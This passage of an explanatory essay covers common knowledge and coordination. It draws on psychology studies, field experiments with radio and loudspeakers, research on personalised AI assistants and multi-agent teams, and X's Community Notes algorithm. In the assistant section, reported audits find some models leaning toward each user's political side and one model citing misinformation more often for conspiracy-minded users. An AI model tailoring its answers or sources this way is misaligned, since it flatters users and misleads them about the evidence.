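These games show what people choose but not what they think the other person knows. A loudspeaker might prompt people to cooperate even if they form no view about each other's knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked about this directly in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. Participants read stories about two people, Edward and Sally, who both know of an event, such as a car crash outside their garden. In one version they see it together. In others, one or both privately find out what the other knows.

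When Edward and Sally saw the car crash together, participants were 88 per cent confident on average that Edward knew about it. They were 76 per cent confident that he was thinking "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and still 73 per cent confident when the thought had six such layers. Participants then read a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and were asked whether such a thought would be justified however many layers it had. For the public event, 63 per cent agreed. In a second study, which used cartoons of two security guards and a coffee spill, 90 per cent did. This is close to David Lewis's proposal that people have reason to believe every layer without working through any of them.

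The participants also made mistakes. In one cartoon the guards stood in separate aisles, each seeing the spill but not the other guard. Participants were still 30 to 36 per cent confident that one guard was thinking about what the other knew, and 18 per cent accepted the 18-layer thought. De Freitas and colleagues call this a vicarious curse of knowledge, in which people who know that two others are informed forget that those two may not know this about each other. The studies were small, with 60 and 57 participants, and used fictional characters. But the mistake could help explain why half of the bakers took a risk that strict reasoning rules out.

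People use the distinction between public and private information to avoid coordination as well as to achieve it. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments on cooperation in markets, innuendo, bystanders in emergencies, charity, embarrassment and moral condemnation. It concludes that people are highly sensitive to whether something is common knowledge and use this strategically.

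The psychologist Steven Pinker described two of these studies in a talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. In one, participants read about a man driving a colleague home who either invites her up to see the view from his balcony or openly proposes sex. After the open proposal, readers were sure what the two understood, what each knew the other understood, and so on. After the hint, they grew less sure with each added layer of "she knows that he knows". A hint lets both people carry on as colleagues if the answer is no. In the other study, people sang an Adele song to judges they could see on a video feed. Singers who believed the judges knew the singers could see them were much more embarrassed than those who believed the judges didn't know. Knowledge also affects how people judge gifts. De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found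 in *Maimonides' Ladder* that people judged a gift more charitable when neither the donor nor the recipient knew who the other was.

### A drama heard alone or together

The political scientist Eric Arias took the question to San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, in 2013. With a local organization he produced an hour-long audio drama about a loving husband who becomes violent. Kumar describes the experiment in *How Media Influence Social Norms*, a policy brief. The loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast the drama, but hills kept the sound from part of the town. This gave four groups:

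| | Received an invitation to listen | Received no invitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the loudspeaker's range** | Invited to listen with others at a meeting | Could hear the broadcast from home |
| **Out of range** | Given a CD to play at home | Heard nothing |

The fieldworkers who delivered the CDs kept other copies out of sight and hinted that each household was getting an exclusive preview. CD listeners heard the same drama as everyone else but had little reason to think their neighbours had heard it.

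Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people. The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people given the CD, those invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group for abused women, 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and 16 points more likely to say they would raise their children to share housework equally. They also more often believed the community saw violence as a serious problem. The loudspeaker alone also changed what people thought their neighbours believed, but its effects on what they said they would do were less clear.

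Those invited to the meeting also became more likely to expect the next generation of men in the town to keep abusing women or to abuse them more. Arias offers two explanations. The broadcast may have made it common knowledge that violence was widespread, as well as that people rejected it, without suggesting anything listeners could do about it. Or people may have expected women to speak out more and some men to retaliate. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a public message can establish a discouraging fact along with the intended one.

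The hills did not divide people at random, so those within range could have differed from the rest in ways that affected the result. The two areas looked alike on the characteristics Arias could measure, and the findings held when he compared only households within 300 metres of the town hall. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, though many others could hear the broadcast from home. A more serious problem is that nearly all the outcomes were answers to an interviewer. People who know that their neighbours have heard a drama against domestic violence may become more careful about what they say without behaving differently at home. The petition is better evidence because signing it was an act, but people also signed in front of the interviewer.

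### Local radio during the Ebola epidemic

Disease records avoid that difficulty. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (González-Torres, 2023) studies a radio campaign in Guinea during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. The campaign urged people to take sick relatives to treatment units instead of nursing them at home, and to give up burial rites in which families washed the body. These things were hard to do alone, because a family that refused to wash its dead broke with custom in front of its neighbours, many of whom had heard that the treatment units were part of a conspiracy.

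Twenty-three of Guinea's 34 prefectures had their own community radio station, and the signals crossed prefecture borders, so González-Torres could compare places that received their own prefecture's station with places that received only a neighbouring prefecture's. Infections followed similar trends in both until early 2015, about seven months after the campaign's official launch, and then fell sooner where the station was local. Resistance to health workers fell at the same time, and a smaller share of Ebola deaths happened outside treatment units. González-Torres estimates that giving a local station to the places that received only a neighbour's would have prevented about 13 per cent of Guinea's cases, or 470 to 500 infections. Sharing a main language with the station made no clear difference.

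Both broadcasts were public, so comparing them doesn't test public against private information. The comparison does suggest that the make-up of the audience matters. Someone in Forécariah who hears that people in neighbouring Kindia have adopted safe burials still has to bury a relative in front of people in Forécariah. But local hosts and leaders may also have been more persuasive or given more useful information, even to listeners who didn't think about who else was listening.

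A survey of 2,466 people at the end of the epidemic gives some support to the first explanation. People who had learned about Ebola from the media, mostly radio, were more likely than those who had learned from doctors or door-to-door visits to think their neighbours now sought treatment when sick. This belief was even more common in places where more people had heard about Ebola in the media. The media had little or no advantage over the other sources for washing with chlorine, which needs nobody else's approval. González-Torres calls this evidence suggestive. Infections may have taken time to fall because people had to learn that others had heard the campaign, or because most stations began it in earnest only in September 2014, when foreign support arrived.

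### Loudspeakers before an election

A much larger experiment, reported in *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter for electoral accountability?* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from publicity. Before Mexico's 2015 municipal elections, the researchers had leaflets delivered in 400 electoral precincts. The leaflets reported how much of a fund for poor areas the local government had misspent, according to federal auditors. In half of the precincts, a team member also carried a loudspeaker through the streets, playing a 30-second message that told people their neighbours were getting the same information and urged them to discuss it. Another 278 precincts got no leaflets.

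The leaflets alone raised the governing party's share of registered voters by about 2 percentage points, apparently because many voters had expected worse. With the loudspeaker, the increase was only 0.7 points. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of precinct, the loudspeaker's estimated effect was −1.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +0.4). It may have done nothing or slightly weakened the leaflets' effect, but it is unlikely to have strengthened it by much. People who got the loudspeaker were also no more likely to report agreeing with others on how to vote.

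This is weaker evidence against common knowledge than it looks, because the loudspeaker created so little of it. In the weeks after the election, about 9 per cent of people in the loudspeaker precincts remembered hearing one, against about 3 per cent elsewhere, though more may have heard it and forgotten. People in the loudspeaker precincts also thought that only slightly more of their neighbours had received the leaflet than people elsewhere did. If the announcement reached only those extra 6 people in 100 and raised support among them by 5 percentage points, overall support would have risen by 0.3 points, which the experiment can't rule out.

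Arias and colleagues also cite an experiment in India in which George, Gupta and Neggers told voters about candidates' criminal records. Some voters learned that many others in their area had been sent the same information, and this made no difference either. Voting may be a poor test of such effects, because a citizen who dislikes the mayor can vote against him in secret at no risk, whatever the neighbours do. Publicity should matter more when voters have to unite behind one of several challengers, or when they would lose favours by deserting a party that goes on to win.

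### Correcting beliefs about others in private

The strongest evidence that people can act on information without its being made public comes from studies of pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied young married men in Riyadh, at a time when Saudi husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. In a sample of 500, 87 per cent said that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others agreed.

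The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their own session of about 30 men from the same part of the city. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The correction raised the share who signed up from 23 to 32 per cent. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of men who had received the correction had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. Six per cent had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent of the other wives. The increase in employment was small and not statistically significant.

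*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect across a political divide. Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for violence, on average by between 245 and 442 per cent. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34 per cent and their stated willingness to take part by 44 per cent. In a later study, support was still lower about a month afterwards. These are survey answers, and the great majority of respondents would never have attacked anyone. The Saudi results are stronger because they include choices with a cost and events months later.

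Neither correction created common knowledge. Each person learned what others thought, but not whether those others had learned it too. The joining game shows that this can keep people from acting, so it matters how the situations of the people who received the corrections differed from Rosa and Tom's.

Rosa's payoff depends on what Tom does, which depends on what he knows. For a Saudi husband who worries about disapproval, the outcome depends mainly on what other men already think. If 87 per cent of them have no objection to working wives, that should reassure him even if they don't know the figure. He can also act alone, since his wife can take a job without any other wife doing so. He still runs some risk, because a man who approves in private may criticize him in public to conform to what he believes most people think. But each household that goes ahead shows others that it is possible,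 so the change can spread without everyone moving at once.

In the weekly meeting example, 80 of the 100 employees want to abolish the meeting, but each thinks only about 30 colleagues agree. They could face either kind of situation. Suppose first that attendance is voluntary, and people go only because they fear that colleagues would think badly of them for staying away. Someone who learns the true figure in private can stop going, because most of her colleagues won't mind. Now suppose that attendance is compulsory. A petition will end the meeting if 50 people sign it, but the manager will resent anyone who signs one that fails. An employee who thinks that only she has received the figure will expect the others to keep guessing 30 and not sign, so she won't sign either. If every employee gets the figure this way, all 80 will know that they are in the majority, but the petition will still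 fail. A message telling all 100 employees that everyone is receiving the same figure could change this.

Partisan violence lies between these cases. A Democrat who learns privately that few Republicans support violence has less reason to support it in self-defence. But she may still believe that Republicans think Democrats are violent, and so expect them to prepare for an attack. To lose that fear, she would also have to learn that Republicans had seen accurate figures about Democrats. Mernyk and colleagues measured individual attitudes, so their experiments don't show whether a private correction would be enough to calm a stand-off between two groups.

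A private correction must also be believable. People who played the CD of the Quialana drama at home heard that the town's citizens thought beating women was wrong, but this private message about their neighbours' views had no detectable effect on them. The Saudi men received a figure based on answers that men from their part of the city had just given in the same session. A character's claim about what "citizens of Quialana" believe offers no such evidence, and listeners may take it as the producers' hope. People who heard the drama over the town's loudspeaker also learned that their neighbours had been listening, which they could not have learned from the CD.

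## What personal AI assistants do to shared understanding

Suppose Rosa questions her AI assistant about the project until she has no doubt that the project is good. She still won't know from that conversation whether Tom has asked his own assistant, or what it told him. An assistant could report what other people think, as the researchers in Riyadh did. That can be enough for someone who can act alone, but Rosa also needs to know what Tom has heard.

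### Three cases

In the joining game, Rosa and Tom each join only if they think the chance of the other joining is at least 0.6. Suppose that anyone who has not heard that the project is good will stay out, and that each thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the other has asked an assistant about it. The outcome then depends on how the assistants answer.

Personal AI assistants may give different people different answers. Rosa's assistant describes the project as good. Tom's has adapted to his caution, so it dwells on the risks and leaves him unconvinced. Rosa and Tom then lack even a shared belief that the project is good, let alone common knowledge of it, and Tom stays out.

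Rosa's and Tom's assistants may give the same answer without either person knowing it. Rosa knows that assistants tailor what they say, so she thinks that if Tom asked, there is a 0.7 chance he heard the same answer. The chance that he both asked and heard it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which makes joining worth at most 5.6. She stays out, and so does Tom, for the same reason. They have a shared belief but not common knowledge, just as when both of the adviser's letters arrived.

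The assistants may also give the same answer and state that everyone who asks this question receives the same words. If both readers believe this, their only remaining doubt is whether the other person asked, so joining is worth up to 8. It is now common 0.8-belief that the project is good, and this could be common knowledge if it were also public that both had asked. Both readers must know that the answers match, because if only Rosa knew, Tom would still stay out, and she could foresee this.

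Identical information is less useful when people need to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine AI agents that could finish all their jobs only if at least six chose one resource and at least two chose the other. Each agent's instructions included a number, and no agent knew whether the others had received the same one. When the numbers differed within each group, nine of 24 groups finished all their jobs, although the total number of agents choosing the first resource hardly changed.

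### Fragmentation and uniformity

In a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu predicted that personalised assistants would give everyone a private filter bubble. Each assistant would learn its user's knowledge, tastes and values and repackage what it found online to suit them. Since text would be easy to generate, two people would have no reason to receive the same article. Even two fans of the same football team would end up with incompatible accounts of the sport, and such a society could not make good decisions together. In *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West add that assistants will humour their users' mistakes because people dislike stubborn chatbots. They acknowledge that personalised AI may not catch on if people care enough about authenticity.

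*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) extends the argument to language. Sarkar imagines a woman named Maya whose colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but an AI made hers for her alone, and she doesn't ask whether they saw the same film. Sarkar argues that as people share fewer experiences, their words take on private associations. AI translators then hide these differences, so conversations seem to succeed when they haven't.

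*Filter Babel* is a thought experiment without data, but Sarkar suggests a test. Researchers could pair people who have used personalised media for a long time, let an AI mediate their conversations, and check whether the two draw different conclusions from exchanges they both think they understood.

The story combines two problems. Maya and her colleague may have seen different films because of personalisation, or they may have seen the same film without finding out, which can happen whenever people watch privately. One of Sarkar's proposals is for AI systems to generate some material from "shared seeds", starting values open to public inspection. This could address both problems, because many users would sometimes see the same thing and could check that they had. Sarkar points out that they might still interpret it differently.

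Other writers worry that assistants will make people too alike. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk alongside fragmentation. If most people rely on assistants with similar training data and objectives, they may come to frame problems and weigh evidence the same way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) traces the problem to training, in which developers combine many people's ratings into a single measure of a good answer. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone.

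Gârbacea's remedy is more personalisation, within shared safety limits. This need not fragment what people know, since an assistant can adjust its tone and level of detail while giving everyone the same facts. Even uniform answers would not create common knowledge unless people knew that others were receiving them too.

### How much answers vary

The evidence suggests that answers are fairly uniform on settled questions and vary more on contested ones. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned opinion through small talk. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held firm whoever was asking. On abortion, they behaved very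 differently:

| System | Answers on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took a position 93% of the time, leaning towards the user's side |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, and with almost nobody else |
| Grok 4.3 | Took a position 15% of the time, siding with conservatives but giving liberals centrist answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 | Took a position about a quarter of the time, leaning towards the user's side |
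| Gemma 4 | Never took a position |

GPT-5.5's answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users differed by about 3 points on average, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

A Gemma user who knew these results could be confident that Gemma had given other users no verdict on abortion either. A GPT user who knew them would realise that GPT's agreement with her is little evidence of how it answers anyone else. Such knowledge can go out of date. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

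Assistants can also cite different evidence to different users. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) asked six newer models about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the models received the same ten search results, and Hagar changed only a short note about the user in the assistant's memory. A note that the user liked a certain publisher raised the share of answers that cited that publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the early citations to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. Notes about being a Democrat or about the user's occupation had no clear effect.

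Another note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54 per cent of its answers, up from 24 per cent. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Hagar measured citations rather than conclusions, so two users might still have reached the same view. If they discussed it, though, they could find that they had relied on different sources.

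Developers who train models on user feedback could widen these differences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) shows that models with politically different audiences can drift towards the preferences of their own users. A single model can also learn to treat its users differently. Telling one small model, Mistral-7B, that the user was a Democrat rather than a Republican changed 19 to 24 per cent of its answers to test questions, but only 3 to 4 per cent of an even smaller model's answers.

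There is also evidence that AI assistants make people's writing more uniform. Sarkar cites a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, who found that AI suggestions push people's writing towards Western styles. People who write alike may still think differently, but Sarkar also cites evidence that writing with an opinionated model shifts the writer's own views. If many people used the same model, their views could converge.

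Memory can also narrow what an assistant offers. *MemBubble* (2026) tests assistants on open-ended questions with many good answers, and finds that assistants with memories of the user generally give a narrower range. This limits what each person sees, but it could make people more or less alike, depending on how similar the assistants' memories of them are.

### Five days of personalised advice

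Timoneda and Hagar used scripted users, so their results show what assistants say but not how it affects people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, involved real users. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that had no information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier sessions, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

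As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, to about the same extent. Personalisation also made no clear difference to how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions people accepted or how intimate they found the conversations. However, the amount people revealed about themselves grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Their comfort with asking other people fell in two of the groups, but not among those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. This could matter for common ground, because when someone asks a friend for advice, they learn what the friend thinks and the friend learns about the problem. But every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether using one caused the fall.

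These results are evidence against the idea that personalisation alone changes people quickly. They don't show whether it fragments shared understanding, because Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether users' beliefs diverged. Five days of conversation about private relationships would also be a poor test of whether people are losing a shared understanding of public affairs.

### Answers in a public thread

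Chatbots can also answer in public. On the social network X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok in a thread, and its reply appears among the other posts. If two people are arguing there, both can read the reply, and each can tell that the other is likely to see it. Because both read the same text, Grok cannot agree with each of them separately, as a private assistant can. If one of them responds to the reply, the other learns that the first has read it.

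A reply in a thread is therefore closer to a public event than an answer in a private chat is. But people may leave the thread for good, and those who read without replying give no sign that they have seen the reply. The reply may also not settle the dispute if one side thinks Grok is biased. Timoneda's findings about Grok come from private conversations and may not apply to threads, where its input can include several people's views at once.

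Posting a screenshot of a private chat is a weaker substitute. Everyone sees the same words, but they may not see what the user told the assistant beforehand, and Timoneda's experiment shows that earlier remarks can change the answer. A sceptical reader may reasonably suspect that the assistant would have given her a different answer.

### How common ground grows through conversation

People also build common ground gradually by talking to one another. In the simulation by Ye and colleagues, each of 500 simulated people has a certainty between −1 and +1 that others know a given item, such as a slang word. Every exchange has four steps:

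1. The sender picks an item to present. The probability of picking an item is proportional to *e*^(5*x*), where *x* is the sender's certainty about it, so senders favour items they think others know.
2. The receiver accepts the item with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−5*x*)), where *x* is now the receiver's own certainty about it.
3. The receiver's response either reaches the sender or gets lost. If it gets lost, the sender fills the gap with a fixed value, from −1 if silence means rejection to +1 if it means acceptance.
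4. The sender's certainty moves a fifth of the way towards that value or towards the response, which is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A receiver who accepted moves a fifth of the way towards +1, while one who rejected the item doesn't change. The receiver also becomes a little less certain about every other item.

Suppose both people start with a certainty of 0.5, and the receiver accepts an item with probability 0.92. The sender's certainty rises to 0.6 if the sender hears of an acceptance and falls to 0.2 if the sender hears of a rejection. If the response gets lost, a sender who takes silence as acceptance also moves to 0.6, even if the receiver rejected the item.

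After many exchanges, Ye and colleagues looked for clusters of people with similar certainties and treated each cluster as having its own common ground:

| Senders take silence as | Responses lost | Items to choose from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Half | 2 to 16 | One common ground |
| Rejection | A tenth | 2 to 8 | Usually one |
| Rejection | A tenth | 16 | About two |
| Neutral | Half | 2 | About two |
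| Neutral | Half | 16 | About twelve |
| Acceptance | Half | 2 or 4 | Several |
| Acceptance | Half | 8 or 16 | None |

Senders who take silence as rejection soon drop most items, so few remain to divide the population. If senders instead take silence as acceptance, they have little reason to drop anything and keep believing that others know items those people may never have accepted.

The model contains no AI, but it can help compare the two worries about assistants. Assistants that gave everyone different material would put more items into circulation, while uniform assistants would put in fewer. In the model, fewer items generally meant fewer clusters, but even with only two items, the population typically split when half the responses were lost and senders treated silence as neutral. Uniform assistants might therefore fail to produce a single common ground if people seldom heard back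 from one another. An assistant that readily accepts whatever its user says could make this worse if the user takes its acceptance as a sign that other people would understand.

The model is limited here because it counts people as having common ground when they hold similar beliefs about what others know, even if they are unaware of the similarity. It therefore includes second-order beliefs but not higher-order ones.

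### One agent each or one for everyone

When assistants book and buy things for people, the assistants themselves have to coordinate. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate AI agent with a single agent that received every user's request. They used four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. The single agent achieved better group results in all four, even when the separate agents could message one another. The table gives average scores in three of the settings for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

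| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone (Opus, Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic, with information arriving in pieces: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85%, 60% | 70%, 45% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 per cent of the orders and bookings that teams completed, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised them. But that agent had read the request before finalising in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, because an agent could check out before reading its messages. Agents that had read the request honoured it 56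 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for those that had not.

As in the two generals problem, sending a message doesn't guarantee that it is read. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. The request then succeeded in 73 per cent of the cases for Opus 5 and 62 per cent for Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent in reruns without the rule.

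In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another, although they still shared patient notes. The agent handling a call often had all the facts it needed but still failed to book the patient in time. The teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71 to 95 per cent when they had clear instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent, without those instructions, succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

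A single agent avoids much of the coordination problem because it holds all the requests and makes all the decisions. It needs no beliefs about what other agents know, and its users don't need to know anything about one another. But this works only if everyone lets one agent decide for them. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise without central planning may not even have a team leader.

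Giving every agent the same priorities may sometimes work instead. In the software queue, separate agents often failed to put the most valuable changes first. In a small follow-up test, the researchers gave every agent the release manager's priorities. Teams of Opus 5 agents then did about as well without a leader as with one. The teams with a leader achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the single agent had.

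## Notes shown only when opposed raters agree

Unlike an assistant's private answer, a correction attached to a public post shows the same words to everyone who opens the post. On X, contributors to a programme called Community Notes write such corrections and rate each other's. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

This rule is a form of bridging. The technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking in 2022 as an alternative to ranking by engagement, which tends to promote divisive posts because they provoke strong reactions. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes* that bridging algorithms use people's past behaviour to identify who usually disagrees. In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn widened the idea to "bridging systems", which aim to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. Bridging can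 be used to rank whole feeds, and the deliberation platform Polis uses a related score. But approval from both sides doesn't amount to mutual understanding until each side learns that the other approves.

### From proposal to display

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch and opened to the whole world in 2024. New contributors can only rate notes. They may write their own once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict. A note then goes through five steps:

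1. A contributor writes a short note on a post, normally with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and tick reasons such as good sources or biased language.
3. An algorithm works out a score from these ratings and from how the same people rated other notes.
4. If the score is at least 0.40, X shows the note under the post to all users. If the score is very low, X classes the note as not helpful. Otherwise the note waits for more ratings.
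5. X recalculates the score as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear and come back. After two weeks X usually fixes the result for good.

X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can recompute the scores. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before X will display it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own account of part of the programme.

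### The rating model

The algorithm counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best predict every rating from this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | How readily people rate notes helpful in general |
| Rater intercept | How generous this rater is compared with others |
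| Rater factor | The rater's viewpoint, as a position on a single scale |
| Note factor | Which end of that scale the note appeals to, and how strongly |
| Note intercept | The approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain |

A note's intercept must reach 0.40 for the note to be shown. The system does not ask raters about their politics. It gives similar factors to people who tend to approve the same notes, but Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, left-leaning raters tend to have negative factors and right-leaning raters positive ones.

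The algorithm also penalises large values, with weights of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). Because the intercept penalty is five times as heavy, the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high score only when viewpoint doesn't account for its ratings. A few ratings may not outweigh the penalty, so notes with few ratings tend to score lower.

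In a small example, two notes have 100 ratings each. Ninety raters are on the left, with a factor of −1, and ten are on the right, with a factor of +1. All are equally generous, so the rater intercepts are zero. The overall mean is 0.2, and we leave out the penalties.

| | Left raters approving | Right raters approving | Total approving | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
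| Note B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 | 0 | 0.6 |

For Note A, the formula must give 1 for left raters and 0 for right raters. An intercept of 0.3 and a factor of −0.5 produce these values, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For Note B, the formula must give 0.8 for both groups, which it does with an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of 0, since 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. X would display Note B and leave Note A pending, although Note A has ten more approvals. No number of further approvals from left raters would change this, because the model already predicts that they will approve of Note A.

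Until February 2022, Note A would have been shown instead of Note B. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe the earlier majority rule, which displayed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were positive. Note A has 90 per cent positive ratings and Note B has 80 per cent.

### What readers can infer from a displayed note

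A reader first learns the correction, which is usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate.

Readers can also learn that people who usually disagree have endorsed the note, but only if they know the display rule. X explains the rule on a help page, but the label on the post may not. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reproduces a January 2025 note headed "Readers added context they thought people might want to know". Someone who saw only that heading would have no reason to think that both sides had approved the note. Even a reader who knows the rule learns only about the raters, who may be a few dozen volunteers, and has to guess whether other people on the two sides would agree with them.

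The third thing to learn is that other people see the same label. X doesn't adapt a note to its reader, so two people looking at the post now can each be confident that the other sees the note, as with a chatbot's reply in a public thread. Timing is the weak point because, according to Bertani and colleagues, notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

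Suppose a popular post wrongly reports that Rosa and Tom's project is bad, and a note corrects it. Rosa has seen the note. She knows that Tom saw the post once, but not when, and that he will join only if the note was there when he saw it. If attention to the post halves every six hours, a note that appears after 26 hours reaches only the last 5 per cent of viewers. Rosa would put Tom's chance of having seen the note at 0.05, and she needs 0.6 to join. The note would have to appear within about four and a half hours to reach that level. A few very slow notes may inflate the 26-hour average, so a typical note could appear sooner.

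Studies of Community Notes have measured how readers respond to notes, but apparently not what readers believe about other readers. In a survey by Twitter (now X), seeing a helpful note made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post. Miller and colleagues cite work by Slaughter and others that found a 46 per cent drop in reposts after a note appeared. The drop could mean that people had stopped believing the post. But reposting also passes on the note, so some people may hold back because their followers would see the correction. Repost counts can't separate this response to publicity from a change of mind.

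### The end of majority rule

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the 2022 switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes. Before the switch, raters fell into two clear camps. Afterwards, contributors disapproved of one another's notes more often, but less along party lines. The share of negative relationships in the network of raters and writers rose from 32 to 39 per cent, while a measure of how neatly that network divides into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

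One possible reason for the extra disapproval is that new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdict, and spotting an obvious flaw takes less work than confirming that a source supports a claim.

Contributors knew from a banner in the rating screen that a note's status now depended on agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed, and they may have adapted to the new rule. But the number of raters also doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, so newcomers could have made the camps less distinct. They don't fully explain the shift, because the camps also became less distinct among people who rated in both periods. Other changes on the platform could also have contributed.

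It is less clear whether the notes got better. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes had a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample also included notes regardless of whether X had displayed them, so the comparison tests what people wrote and provides little evidence on whether the new rule picks better notes than the old one.

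### Notes that never appear

Most notes reach only other contributors. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had displayed 10.0 per cent of them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that, of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4 per cent counted as helpful in June 2026 and 87.1 per cent were still waiting for more ratings. The share is slightly higher for posts, because one post can attract several notes: about 13 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note have a displayed one.

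Critics object that the rule hides true but contested corrections. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never won enough agreement to be shown. Bridging withholds such notes by design. If one side rejects a true statement about vote counting, the algorithm treats the note just like Note A.

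The harm from withholding an accurate note depends on what the notes are for. Readers who only want to know whether a post is true lose useful information. But if X displayed Note A, readers could no longer infer from seeing a note that both sides accept it. Right-leaning readers might reasonably take Note A as one more claim by their opponents.

A missing note is also hard to interpret. The post may be accurate, nobody may have written a note, too few people may have rated the note, or the raters may have split. A seven-to-five committee vote shows everyone where the disagreement lies, but most readers never find out that raters voted on a note and split.

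### Notes that disappear

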